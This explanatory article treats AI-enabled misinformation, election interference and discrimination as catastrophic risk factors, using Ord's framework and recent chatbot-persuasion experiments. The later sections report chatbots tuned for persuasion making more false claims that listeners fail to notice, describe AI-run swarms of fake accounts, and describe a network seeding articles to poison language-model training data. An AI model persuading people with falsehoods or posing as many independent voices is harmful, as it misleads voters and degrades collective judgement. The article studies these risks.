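# AI-enabled misinformation, election interference and injustice as catastrophic risk factors

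## Risk factors and a society's capacity to function

An existential risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe without necessarily being one. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. Both terms come from the study of existential risk, a field that took shape after the philosopher Nick Bostrom published an article on human extinction scenarios in 2002. The field has mostly sorted dangers by their source, such as asteroids, nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, and artificial intelligence (AI) that humans fail to control. A single risk factor can make several of these dangers worse. Hostility between powerful countries, for example, may do so even if it kills nobody directly.

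Three harms that AI can cause or worsen may be risk factors for catastrophe. Misinformation is false or misleading information, whatever the intention behind it. Election interference is illegitimate action to change who votes, how they vote, how officials count the votes or whether people accept the result. Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified disadvantage to a group caused by an automated system or its use. The worry is that enough of these harms together leave a society less able to see a serious danger coming and to act on it, even though a single fake video or biased hiring tool will not end civilisation.

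### Existential and global catastrophe

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) reports Bostrom's definition of existential risk, which covers both the annihilation of intelligent life that began on Earth and outcomes that permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *What is existential security?*, an online essay on Ord's vocabulary, lists three forms this destruction could take: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia.

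People in the field worry just as much about some catastrophes short of extinction, which a definition limited to extinction would leave out, though it would be cleaner. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a nuclear war or pandemic whose survivors live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. She counts any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse, as an existential catastrophe.

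A global catastrophe is an event that does very great harm across the world but from which humanity may recover. The possibility of recovery, rather than the number of deaths, separates it from an existential catastrophe. *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, Maheshwari's review of Ord's book, retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's population with one that kills everybody. Both wars destroy the present, but only the second is certain to destroy the future as well, because survivors of the first might rebuild after some centuries.

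Humanity has recovered from catastrophes such as the Black Death. Ord said in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), that it killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans, very roughly a tenth of the world's population at the time. Extinction would take much more. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually all humans across the wide range of environments they inhabit.

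One weakness in the definition of existential catastrophe is that it depends on permanence, which nobody can observe. This matters for harms that work through society. Greaves imagines an evaluator speaking shortly after a worldwide totalitarian takeover that looks permanent. If the regime later turns out to be short-lived, then on one natural definition no existential catastrophe took place. Anyone living through a collapse would face the same difficulty.

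The word "potential" is also a weak point, because its meaning depends on what one values. *Democratising Risk* objects that defining existential risk by lost value ties the field to a particular group's value system, and proposes studying the risks separately from the ethics of extinction and of different forms of society. The definition affects how injustice is classified. Ord would count a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe in itself. Discrimination in lending or policing is a grave wrong but not an existential catastrophe, so it enters the discussion only if it makes some catastrophe more likely.

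*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe as a family of endpoints and describes any future state under three headings: biological survival, civilisational capacity, and meaningful human agency. These do not share a scale, so they cannot be combined into a single severity score. Keeping them separate is meant to stop an argument from moving unnoticed from plausible and serious AI-related harm to the much stronger conclusion that humanity could disappear or permanently lose its potential. Arguments about risk factors are especially prone to this error because they argue from ordinary harms to extraordinary ones.

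### How to measure a risk factor

Ord's standard example of a risk factor is war between great powers, the world's most powerful countries or blocs. Such a war need not threaten extinction by itself, but Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen explain that it could push the countries involved towards using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or towards developing worse ones. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord said that great-power war was the background to the development of the atomic bomb, and that friction between great powers was the background to the nuclear build-up of the Cold War. Tse (2018), in *Risks from great power conflicts*, compares great-power conflict with smoking. Tobacco use is not a disease, but it leads to death in many ways, and public health officials count it among the causes of the world's burden of illness.

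To put a size on a factor, Ord suggests imagining a button. Take the total existential risk over the coming century, from all sources together. Then suppose that someone could press a button and guarantee that no great-power war would occur. How far would the total fall? The fall is the factor's contribution. Written out:

contribution now = total risk at the factor's present level − total risk at its lowest level

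The same subtraction works in the other direction and gives the room for things to get worse:

possible further rise = total risk at the factor's worst level − total risk at its present level

Suppose, for illustration, that total existential risk over a century is 6% today, but would be 5% if some factor were at its minimum and 8% if it reached its worst level. The factor then contributes 1 percentage point now and could add 2 more. A factor that contributes little now may still deserve attention if it could add much more later, which is a realistic possibility for any harm that a fast-moving technology worsens.

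Ord guesses that removing the prospect of great-power war would eliminate about a tenth of the total existential risk this century. He puts that total at one in six, so the prospect of war contributes about 1.7 percentage points. He puts the risk from asteroids far below one percent, so people who work on international peace may be doing more to protect humanity's future than people who track asteroids, even though only the asteroid researchers seem to be working on an existential risk. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* estimates a 0.05% to 2% chance of an existential catastrophe resulting directly from war in the next century. Ord's estimate is broader because it also includes the damage that rivalry does to cooperation on every other danger, whether or not a war breaks out.

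A security factor is the reverse of a risk factor: a condition that lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe. Ord mentions better education as a possible one. (He uses "existential security" for something different, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low.)

Pressing the button changes one condition and lets the consequences follow, so it isolates the effect of that condition. Comparing a country that has a great deal of misinformation with one that has little does not, because the countries will also differ in wealth, schooling and much else. Learning something new about a danger doesn't either, because it changes our estimate of the risk and not the risk itself. Ord draws this distinction for climate change in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk he gave almost four years after the book. Efforts to limit emissions reduced the risk. Better estimates of how strongly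 the climate responds to carbon dioxide also lowered the assessed risk, but only by showing that the danger had always been smaller than people feared. Only the first kind of change is evidence of how large a risk factor is.

How much a risk factor contributes also depends on what counts as its minimum. For war the minimum is fairly clear, since one can picture a century without a great-power war. It is less clear for misinformation, because every society has had some. In the invented example, misinformation contributes 1 percentage point if the 5% risk belongs to an imaginary world with no false information at all. If the minimum is instead the level of twenty years ago, and returning to it would lower the risk only to 5.6%, the contribution is 0.4 points. Anyone who calls misinformation a large risk factor therefore needs to say what level they are comparing today's with.

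The contributions of different risk factors cannot simply be added together, either. Suppose that removing factor A alone would cut the risk from 6% to 5%, and that removing factor B alone would do the same. Removing both might cut it only to 4.5%, because A raises the risk partly through B. Ord sees no harm in such overlaps as long as nobody adds up the separate figures. Misinformation, election interference and discrimination overlap because false stories are one means of interfering in an election and often target minorities, so three separate estimates would count some of the same damage twice.

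Ord's remarks on climate change mostly explain what makes a risk factor large. He puts the chance that climate change itself destroys humanity's potential this century at about one in a thousand, and guesses, very roughly, that it contributes between 0.1% and 1% as a risk factor. The obvious way for it to contribute is by making another disaster worse, but it is hard to reach a notable increase in risk this way. He puts the extinction risk from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000 per century. If there were a one in 20 chance of extreme warming, and that warming multiplied the pandemic risk by ten, the total risk would rise by less than 0.005 percentage points.

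Even a mild effect on a large risk can add substantially to the total risk. Ord puts the risk from AI that does not share human goals at one in ten and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30. If the strain of climate change on governments and international bodies increased each of these by a tenth, it would add more than one percentage point. Ord describes this as sketching out combinations of numbers, and his account does not establish the figure of a tenth. The reasoning is still sound. A factor matters most when it affects the largest risks, even weakly, and a general weakening of a society's ability to solve problems would affect all of them at once.

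Ord himself, quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, says that each estimate in his table of risks shows only the right order of magnitude and could easily be three times too high or too low. *A critique of The Precipice*, written by four participants in an exercise in organised criticism, found no evidence that forecasting is useful more than about five years ahead. It also notes that unprecedented events provide no track record for correcting a forecaster's mistakes. The four could not agree on whether unreliable numbers are better than none. Ord's measure is probably best used to lay out the question, because it forces people to say what they are comparing with what, and not to provide answers to the nearest percentage point.

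### Collective capacity

Ord suggests in *The Precipice* that an easy way to find risk factors is to look for stressors on humanity or on its ability to make good decisions. When Wiblin and colleagues asked whether climate change is a risk factor because it distracts people, Ord preferred to call it a stressor on national and international relations, and agreed that it uses up the capacity to solve problems.

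A society's collective capacity to deal with a threat is its ability to notice the threat, agree on enough facts to act, decide what to do, carry out the decision, and correct its mistakes. These steps need not happen in strict order, and a society can be good at some and poor at others. People can disagree about a great deal and still agree on enough to evacuate a town.

Covid-19 put all five to work. Ord did not consider it an existential risk, but it was a global catastrophe on any ordinary reading, and *The Precipice Revisited* has material on each step:

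- Noticing. Ord argues that if China had had a technique called metagenomic sequencing in use, which reads all the genetic material in a sample and compares it with known organisms, doctors would have known in 2019 that they were facing a new pathogen whose closest match was SARS.
- Agreeing and deciding. He had expected humanity to unite against a clear and present danger. It did so for a few months, and then the response became increasingly polarised along existing national and political lines.
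- Carrying out. He thinks that the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fell well short of their reputations, and he repeats a hypothesis that their skills had withered over decades in which nobody tested them. Vaccine developers, on the other hand, had several different vaccines ready within a single year, when the fastest earlier case had taken ten.
- Correcting. Spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointingly weak in Britain afterwards, and weaker still in the United States.

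This is one observer's verdict on one pandemic, and others would judge some of the steps differently. But it does show that a society can handle some steps well and others badly. Scientists produced a vaccine at record speed in countries where politicians and citizens disagreed about almost everything else. So evidence that AI damages one of the five steps, such as agreement on facts, is not enough by itself to establish that a society has become helpless. Researchers would also need to find out how far strength in one step makes up for weakness in another.

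Ord sometimes writes of humanity as if it were a single agent that could be more or less wise. Maheshwari doubts this, because a group agent needs some procedure for making decisions, and humanity as a whole does not seem to have one. Her doubt is a good reason to attribute capacity to countries, cities and international bodies, which do have such procedures. It also makes the wider argument harder to support, because damage to one country's capacity makes a worldwide catastrophe more likely only if that country's failure matters elsewhere, for instance because it has nuclear weapons or is where an outbreak begins.

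Resilience is easily confused with collective capacity. It is the ability to absorb a shock, keep essential functions going and recover. *A critique of The Precipice* divides the systems that support it into those people need to survive, such as water, food, medicine and shelter, and those they need to recover, such as energy, building material and preserved knowledge. Resilience is partly physical, so a farming region with full grain stores, its own wells and an inattentive, indecisive government may come through a disaster better than a well-informed, well-governed city with three days' food. The two support each other, since somebody has to decide to fill the grain stores, but a loss of capacity does not immediately reduce resilience.

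In 2020, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues used the term "epistemic security" for protecting the processes by which a society produces, shares, takes in and assesses reliable information. Epistemic security most directly helps a society notice threats and agree on facts, and it also helps correct mistakes. But a society's capacity to function depends on more than good information. A parliament may have excellent information about a coming flood and remain deadlocked over who will pay for the wall. Misinformation threatens epistemic security almost by definition. Election interference can do its main damage elsewhere, by putting the wrong people in office or leaving it unclear who holds office. Discrimination may do much of its damage where officials need the cooperation of people they have treated badly.

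### Trust and trustworthiness

A society's capacity to function depends on how well people's trust in institutions matches how trustworthy those institutions are, meaning how competent, honest and reliable they are on the matter in question. Opinion polls measure trust, which is people's attitude towards an institution or source. A decline in trust does not by itself show that something has gone wrong, although discussions of these risk factors tend to treat it that way.

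If a government wrongly concludes that a new disease is mild, and its people trust it, offices stay open, hospitals order no extra supplies, and nearly everyone follows official advice. This society would look healthy to a pollster because it agrees on the facts, decides quickly and carries out its decisions smoothly, but each of these strengths makes the error more harmful. Such a country needs people who doubt the official view and have some means of making officials listen. It also needs less unquestioning trust, or at least institutions that do not depend on it.

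Suppose a water authority concealed contamination for years until residents found out. When its managers later discover a new hazard and tell everyone to boil their water, many residents ignore the notice and some fall ill. Their distrust is reasonable given the authority's record, but it leaves the town unable to carry out a simple protective measure. The town's capacity is low because of what the authority did, so the authority would have to become reliable and let outsiders check that it has. A publicity campaign to restore confidence would be the wrong remedy as long as the authority has not changed.

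Real institutions fall between these two. Ord entered the pandemic with very high regard for the two health agencies he later criticised. If his criticism is fair, he had trusted them more than they deserved, and a drop in public confidence recorded by a poll would have been at least partly a justified correction.

The same change in a poll can therefore be good or bad. A survey of trust would show a similar drop whether a fabricated recording turned the public against a competent health agency or an accurate exposé turned it against a corrupt one, but only the first destroys something of value. Trust is also not simply a risk factor or a security factor. In *The Precipice*, Ord allows for variables that raise existential risk over one part of their range and lower it over another. Economic growth may be one of these, and trust looks like a strong candidate. A society without trust cannot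 coordinate, but one with unlimited trust cannot catch its leaders' errors. So evidence that AI lowers trust is evidence of harm only when combined with evidence that the trust was deserved.

### Harms that do not depend on misalignment

Much of the writing on AI and existential risk concerns misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. The harms discussed here come from people and institutions using AI, or from ordinary faults in it, and would occur even if no system ever pursued a goal of its own. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen use a classification from the AI governance scholars Zwetsloot and Dafoe that helps categorize these harms. Accident risks arise when a fault or oversight makes a system behave in unexpected and harmful ways. Misuse risks arise when someone deliberately uses a system to do harm. Structural risks arise from how a technology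 changes the environment in which people and institutions act.

An election could involve accidents, misuse and structural harm. A chatbot that gives voters the wrong polling date because of an error in its data is an accident. A campaign that commissions a deepfake, a realistic video of something that did not happen, to show its opponent taking a bribe is misuse. If fakes become so common that voters stop believing genuine recordings, the harm is structural, because no single system malfunctioned and no single person intended that result. Discrimination can arise in the same three ways. A fault in a benefits system may single out one group by accident, or an official may choose the system because it singles out that group. Many employers may also buy similar screening software for legitimate reasons, and the same applicants are then rejected everywhere.

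The classification matters because each kind of harm calls for a different response. Engineers can fix a faulty chatbot, and prosecutors can pursue a campaign that commissions fakes. Structural harm has no obvious culprit or remedy. It is also the easiest of the three to overlook and the hardest to measure, because it consists of changes in how millions of people behave.

Misalignment, in which a system pursues unintended goals, would usually count as an accident in this scheme rather than as a fourth category. Competition between companies or states might make such accidents more likely, which is a structural cause. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen give an example involving states. The belief that rival powers are in an AI arms race could inhibit international coordination and give developers a reason to skimp on safety precautions, whether or not the belief is true.

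The separation is based on how a harm begins, whatever it later leads to. Misinformation might make a pandemic worse or a nuclear crisis harder to calm. It might also prevent legislators from agreeing on how to regulate a dangerous AI system, which would raise the risk from misalignment even though misalignment did not cause the misinformation. On Ord's figures, this last route may be the most important, because he ranks AI that does not share human goals as the largest single danger of the century. Someone who considers that danger imaginary will think that misinformation, election interference and injustice contribute less to catastrophic risk.

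### The argument in four steps

The case for treating these harms as catastrophic risk factors can now take a form that evidence could support or undermine:

1. AI increases misinformation, election interference and discrimination, or makes them more damaging.
2. These harms reduce collective capacity.
3. Reduced capacity makes a catastrophe more likely.
4. The increase is large enough to matter.

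Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen proposed an early version of this argument as a hypothesis and mapped causal pathways from existing AI to known existential risks. The argument is only as strong as its weakest step, and strong evidence for one step doesn't support the others. For example, AI may have multiplied the amount of false material online while people believe no more falsehoods than before. In that case, AI would have increased misinformation without reducing anyone's capacity to act.

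AI also has to account for a meaningful share of the harm. People spread false stories, rigged elections and discriminated against one another long before computers existed. In the invented example, the factor contributed 1 percentage point to a total risk of 6%. If the total would have been 5.8% without AI, then AI accounts for 0.2 points of that contribution and older causes account for the other 0.8. People often cite evidence that misinformation is a risk factor to support the separate, narrower claim that AI-enabled misinformation is one.

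A full account would also have to include AI's benefits. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI could help people devise and coordinate responses to the dangers they face, but they do not assess the net effect. That is a reasonable limit for a paper that sets out to describe harms. But AI might make a society less able to agree on facts and so much better at detecting outbreaks that its total risk falls.

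The requirement that the increase be large enough to matter responds to a warning from Ord, who told Wiblin and colleagues that the idea of a risk factor is dangerous because many things people already consider important for society would qualify to some degree. People may conclude that whatever they already wanted to work on reduces existential risk, and pay less attention to specific, neglected dangers. Even a large factor can be a poor use of effort if almost everything affects it and each contribution is tiny. The claim that misinformation has some effect on existential risk is therefore almost uninformative. The size of that effect can at least be compared with Ord's rough guesses for other factors, which are one to two percentage points for great-power war and between 0.1 and 1 percentage point for climate change.

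Finally, "catastrophe" in the third step can mean a global catastrophe or an existential one. Weak institutions may well turn an outbreak or a financial crash into a global catastrophe, and researchers can study past disasters to learn whether they do. Humanity has never suffered an existential catastrophe. Ord told Fitch that humanity has done a great job of learning through trial and error, but that this method is unavailable for a disaster that leaves no chance to do better next time. Estimates for existential catastrophes therefore have to rest on indirect evidence and reasoned conjecture. Because the evidence differs in kind, a reader could reasonably find the argument convincing for global catastrophes and remain quite unsure about existential ones.

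## Misinformation and whether AI makes people believe it

AI has made false text, images and recordings much cheaper to produce, but they can weaken a society's ability to agree on facts only if people come across them and believe them. Experiments since 2024 show that a conversation with a chatbot can shift political opinions more than most campaign material does, and that chatbots set up to be persuasive tend to make more false claims. Researchers know far less about how often chatbots shift opinions in everyday life, where people also hear opposing views.

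### What counts as misinformation

Misinformation can be an honest mistake, whereas disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. A man who misreads a letter and tells his neighbours the wrong polling date spreads misinformation. If he invents the date to stop them voting, he spreads disinformation. Persuasion means changing what someone thinks or does by argument or appeal, and it can rest on truths or falsehoods. Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but most accounts describe influence that bypasses a person's judgement, for example by playing on a fear or hiding a fact the person would want to know.

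Advocates can mislead people without saying anything false. Suppose a leaflet against a mayor truthfully reports that burglaries rose in three districts during her term, that she cut the police budget in her second year, and that her cousin's firm won a road contract. It omits that burglaries fell in the other eleven districts, that she restored the budget a year later, and that the cousin's firm made the lowest of six sealed bids. Many readers would conclude that the mayor is corrupt and bad at fighting crime, though the full record supports neither conclusion.

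The leaflet is misinformation because it is misleading. It is also disinformation if the writer knew the missing facts and wanted readers to draw the wrong conclusion. In general, it is hard to distinguish misleading omission from ordinary advocacy, because every argument leaves something out and nobody expects an advocate to make the opponent's case. One workable test is whether a fair-minded reader would withdraw the conclusion on learning what the writer omitted, though honest people may apply this test differently.

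Checking statements for accuracy does not reliably catch messages that mislead by omission. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for presidential candidates and a second AI system rated their messages for accuracy from 0 to 100. One message in favour of Donald Trump criticised a proposed tax on very wealthy households' gains from assets they have not yet sold. It scored 95, although the rating came with a note that the message stressed the drawbacks and made Trump's approach look better. Another message correctly reported Trump's promise to protect Social Security and Medicare, the US pension and health programmes for older people, but scored 75 because it left out his earlier openness to cuts. The system penalised the second omission heavily but the first hardly at all, so accuracy scores like these probably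 miss a good deal of misleading material.

### How much people make, see and believe

AI could change how much false content people make, how much of it others see, and how much of it they believe. A rough formula connects the three:

new false beliefs = items made × average views per item × share of views that convince somebody

Suppose propagandists publish 1,000 false articles, each gets 100 views, and one view in 100 convinces the reader. The articles create 1,000 new false beliefs. If AI lets the propagandists publish 10,000 articles but readers have no more time than before, each article gets 10 views instead of 100, and the articles still create 1,000 new false beliefs.

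*Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), by Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, makes the best-known case that extra misinformation from generative AI mostly goes unread. It argues that false stories were already plentiful before generative AI, yet most people in wealthy democracies see few of them. A small minority, often strongly partisan or distrustful of institutions, consumes most of the misinformation and can already find as much as it wants. The paper concludes that demand and distribution, rather than supply, limit how much misinformation people consume.

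They also thought better fakes would change little. Forgers have had photo-editing software for decades, and a genuine picture with a false caption often works just as well. They doubted that tailoring messages to individuals makes them much more persuasive, and a campaign still has to get each message to the right person.

In 2016, before generative AI, Russia's state-backed Internet Research Agency ran an influence operation on Twitter. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the operation's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper adds that the operation also aimed to spread doubt and distrust, so failing to change opinions would not make it a complete failure.

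The argument about quantity still looks right. But much of the evidence that demand for misinformation is low comes from rich countries with easy access to established news outlets, and it may not apply elsewhere. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) compares Mali and Ethiopia, which share armed conflict, disputed political legitimacy, polarised online audiences and constrained media. People there may not want falsehoods any more than Canadians do, but they probably have fewer ways to check what they read.

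The argument also applies better to articles and pictures than to conversation. A chatbot that answers a reader's objections might convince a larger share of the people who see its messages. A network of fake accounts that joins a reader's own discussion group might increase the number of times false claims are viewed. Either would increase false beliefs even if demand for misinformation stayed the same.

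### What happens when people talk to a persuasive chatbot

Lin and colleagues tested whether talking to a chatbot changes voters' preferences during real election campaigns. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. They rated their preference before and after the conversation on a scale from 0 for Harris to 100 for Trump. Those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who talked to the pro-Harris one, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.0 to 3.7.

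The same comparison found a gap of about 10 points in both Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118 participants) before their 2025 elections. These figures measure the difference between the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposite sides. If both were equally persuasive, each moved people by only about half as much.

Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect on a less familiar question. About 500 people in Massachusetts talked to a chatbot that argued for or against a ballot measure on legalising psychedelic drugs. Among participants without strong views, the two groups ended up nearly 23 points apart. Most Americans had firmer opinions about Trump than about psychedelics, so people may be easiest to persuade on subjects they have thought about least.

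For comparison, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. But advertising reaches far more people than any experiment, and a shift on an opinion scale does not translate directly into votes.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes chatbots persuasive. They recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and had them discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

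Talking with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, shifted people's views 2.9 percentage points more than reading a 200-word persuasive text by the same model, which made conversation 41% more effective. With the larger GPT-4.5, the advantage was 52%. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages in the United States were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The advantage of conversation may therefore depend on the model, the subject or how the conversation is conducted.

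Both teams found little benefit from tailoring. Giving the models personal information about participants added only 0.4 points in the British experiments. This fits what Simon, Altay and Mercier expected and contradicts a common fear that AI will persuade people mainly by exploiting their personal information.

Larger models were only moderately more persuasive, with ten times as much computing power in training adding about 1.6 points. Instructions and further training could add as much or more. In one test, the researchers trained a separate model on earlier conversations to predict which of at least a dozen draft replies would move the participant most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a version of GPT-4o. Propagandists would therefore not need the largest models, and a company's safeguards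 on its own chatbot would not stop people who run a different model.

### Why chatbots persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues told the models to use one of eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling, appeals to the listener's moral values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sympathetic questions and listening. The most effective prompt told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only asked the model to be as persuasive as it could. Appeals to moral values and deep canvassing were less effective than that basic prompt.

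The researchers then counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and differences in density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the conditions they tested.

Lin and colleagues found something similar when they told chatbots to avoid facts and evidence. The gap between opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

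*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by comparing AI with skilled humans. It reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, talked by text with either a human or an AI system, and rated the proposal again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

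| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinions (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters had two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made over 50% more checkable claims, but their persuasiveness did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

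The AI was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters when the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. An unrestricted AI reply averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while a debater typically took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. Under the limits, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and participants rated its arguments as weaker and reported learning less. The limits changed several things at once, including the number of words, so the result does not prove that making fewer claims was enough to remove the AI's lead. But the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did when the researchers put both in the same statistical model.

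These results suggest that a chatbot can persuade people simply by producing evidence, or what looks like evidence, faster than a person can type it or a listener can check it.

### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the chatbots' claims in the 2025 experiments as accurate, using an AI system whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when instructed to supply information, compared with 78% under other instructions. A newer version of the same model was 3.5 points more persuasive than an older one, but its accuracy rate was almost 13 points lower.

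The researchers also estimated that a chatbot combining all the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. It would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average across the experiments was 5.6 claims, 16.0% of them inaccurate. A listener would therefore receive between six and seven false claims instead of about one, and about three times as many true claims as in the average conversation.

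Falsehood itself does not seem to make a model more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Models probably make false claims because, when told to keep supplying evidence, they run out of good evidence and start using bad evidence.

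Participants in the 2026 contest were poor at noticing false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy these systems than on audiences.

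In Lin and colleagues' US experiment, the pro-Trump chatbot's statements were considerably less accurate than the pro-Harris chatbot's. The same difference appeared when they generated opening messages with twelve other models. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots supporting the more right-wing candidates were also less accurate, but by smaller margins. The AI system that rated accuracy might have shared the political leanings of the models it judged, so the researchers asked a balanced group of about 800 Democrats and Republicans to review 80 of its judgements. On average, the group agreed with every one.

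The three studies do not show how many people ended up believing a particular false claim. Apart from one experiment that measured donations, their main outcome was an opinion about a candidate or policy, which is not true or false. Coming to favour a different housing policy is not the same as believing something false, and changing one another's minds is part of how a democracy works. The studies do show that people who received false claims were also persuaded, and that they rarely noticed the falsehoods.

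### How long the effects last, and what the experiments leave out

Effects on opinion fade. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the later contest again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

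Lin and colleagues also report that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month. They based this figure on people who had changed position during the conversation, measuring how much of that change remained later. A plain comparison of the two groups at follow-up, which keeps the benefit of random assignment, found no statistically significant difference in candidate preference. The researchers say the follow-up had too few people to detect an effect of the size they expected, and they support this with simulations. Their explanation is plausible, but the persistence of the US result is less certain than the one-third figure suggests.

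Donations followed the same pattern as opinions. In the fourth experiment of the 2026 study, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI system or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a control conversation, more than three times the canvassers' 6.6 pence. When participants received another £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the researchers detected no effect from either the AI or the canvassers.

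The setting was also unusually favourable to persuasion. Researchers recruited and paid the participants, whose conversations in the contest over policy lasted a median of 14 minutes. Outside a survey, people can end the conversation whenever they want. The participants also did not hear a rival chatbot argue the opposite case afterwards. Vargiu and Nai point out that real campaigns contain many competing messages and that people choose which sources to avoid.

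Other features of these studies may have made the effects smaller than they would be in practice. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), which may have put them on their guard. In the 2026 contest, participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a machine. Studies of a single conversation also cannot measure what happens when somebody consults the same chatbot every day for a year. Daily use might sustain an effect that would otherwise fade.

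### How AI could reach more people

Even a very persuasive conversation has little effect on public opinion if few people have it. In a hypothetical city of a million people, a post that reaches 600,000 and shifts each by half a point would move average opinion by 0.3 points. A chatbot that talks with 20,000 and shifts each by 10 points would move it by 0.2. The chatbot would have twenty times the effect per person but a smaller effect overall. Simon, Altay and Mercier could accept every result about dialogue and still maintain that distribution is the real obstacle.

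Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold text conversations with the public, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The company behind a popular chatbot therefore already has the audience that a propagandist would have to find. If such a chatbot gave slanted or false answers, whether by design or through a fault, they would reach people who had come to it with questions and were not looking for misinformation.

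Schroeder and colleagues describe a malicious AI swarm as a group of fake accounts controlled by AI. The accounts keep stable identities and memories, pursue shared goals in varied words, adjust to people's responses in real time, and can work across several platforms with little human supervision. Older networks of automated accounts were easier to detect because they mostly repeated the same material on a schedule. In a swarm, one account might spend months discussing football in a local group before it mentions an election, while another posts about childcare in a different dialect.

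A swarm of accounts could mislead people even if none of them wrote anything false. People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If one operator runs fifty accounts that appear to belong to different residents, readers may mistake the operator's opinion for fifty independent ones.

That would damage collective judgement. When 100 people estimate a quantity and their errors are independent, the errors mostly cancel, and the typical error of their average is a tenth of one person's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of the average is about half of one person's, and asking many more people barely reduces it. A swarm that pushes everybody's guesses in the same direction creates this kind of correlation, so the group is much less likely to be right even though it looks as large and confident as before.

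Schroeder and colleagues also describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda, which duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that are awkward to use and have few visitors. The network apparently publishes the articles for software that collects training text for language models, so it doesn't need human readers. If the articles get through developers' filters, future chatbots may repeat their claims to people who would never have visited the sites. The demand argument doesn't apply to these people, because they did not go looking for the falsehood.

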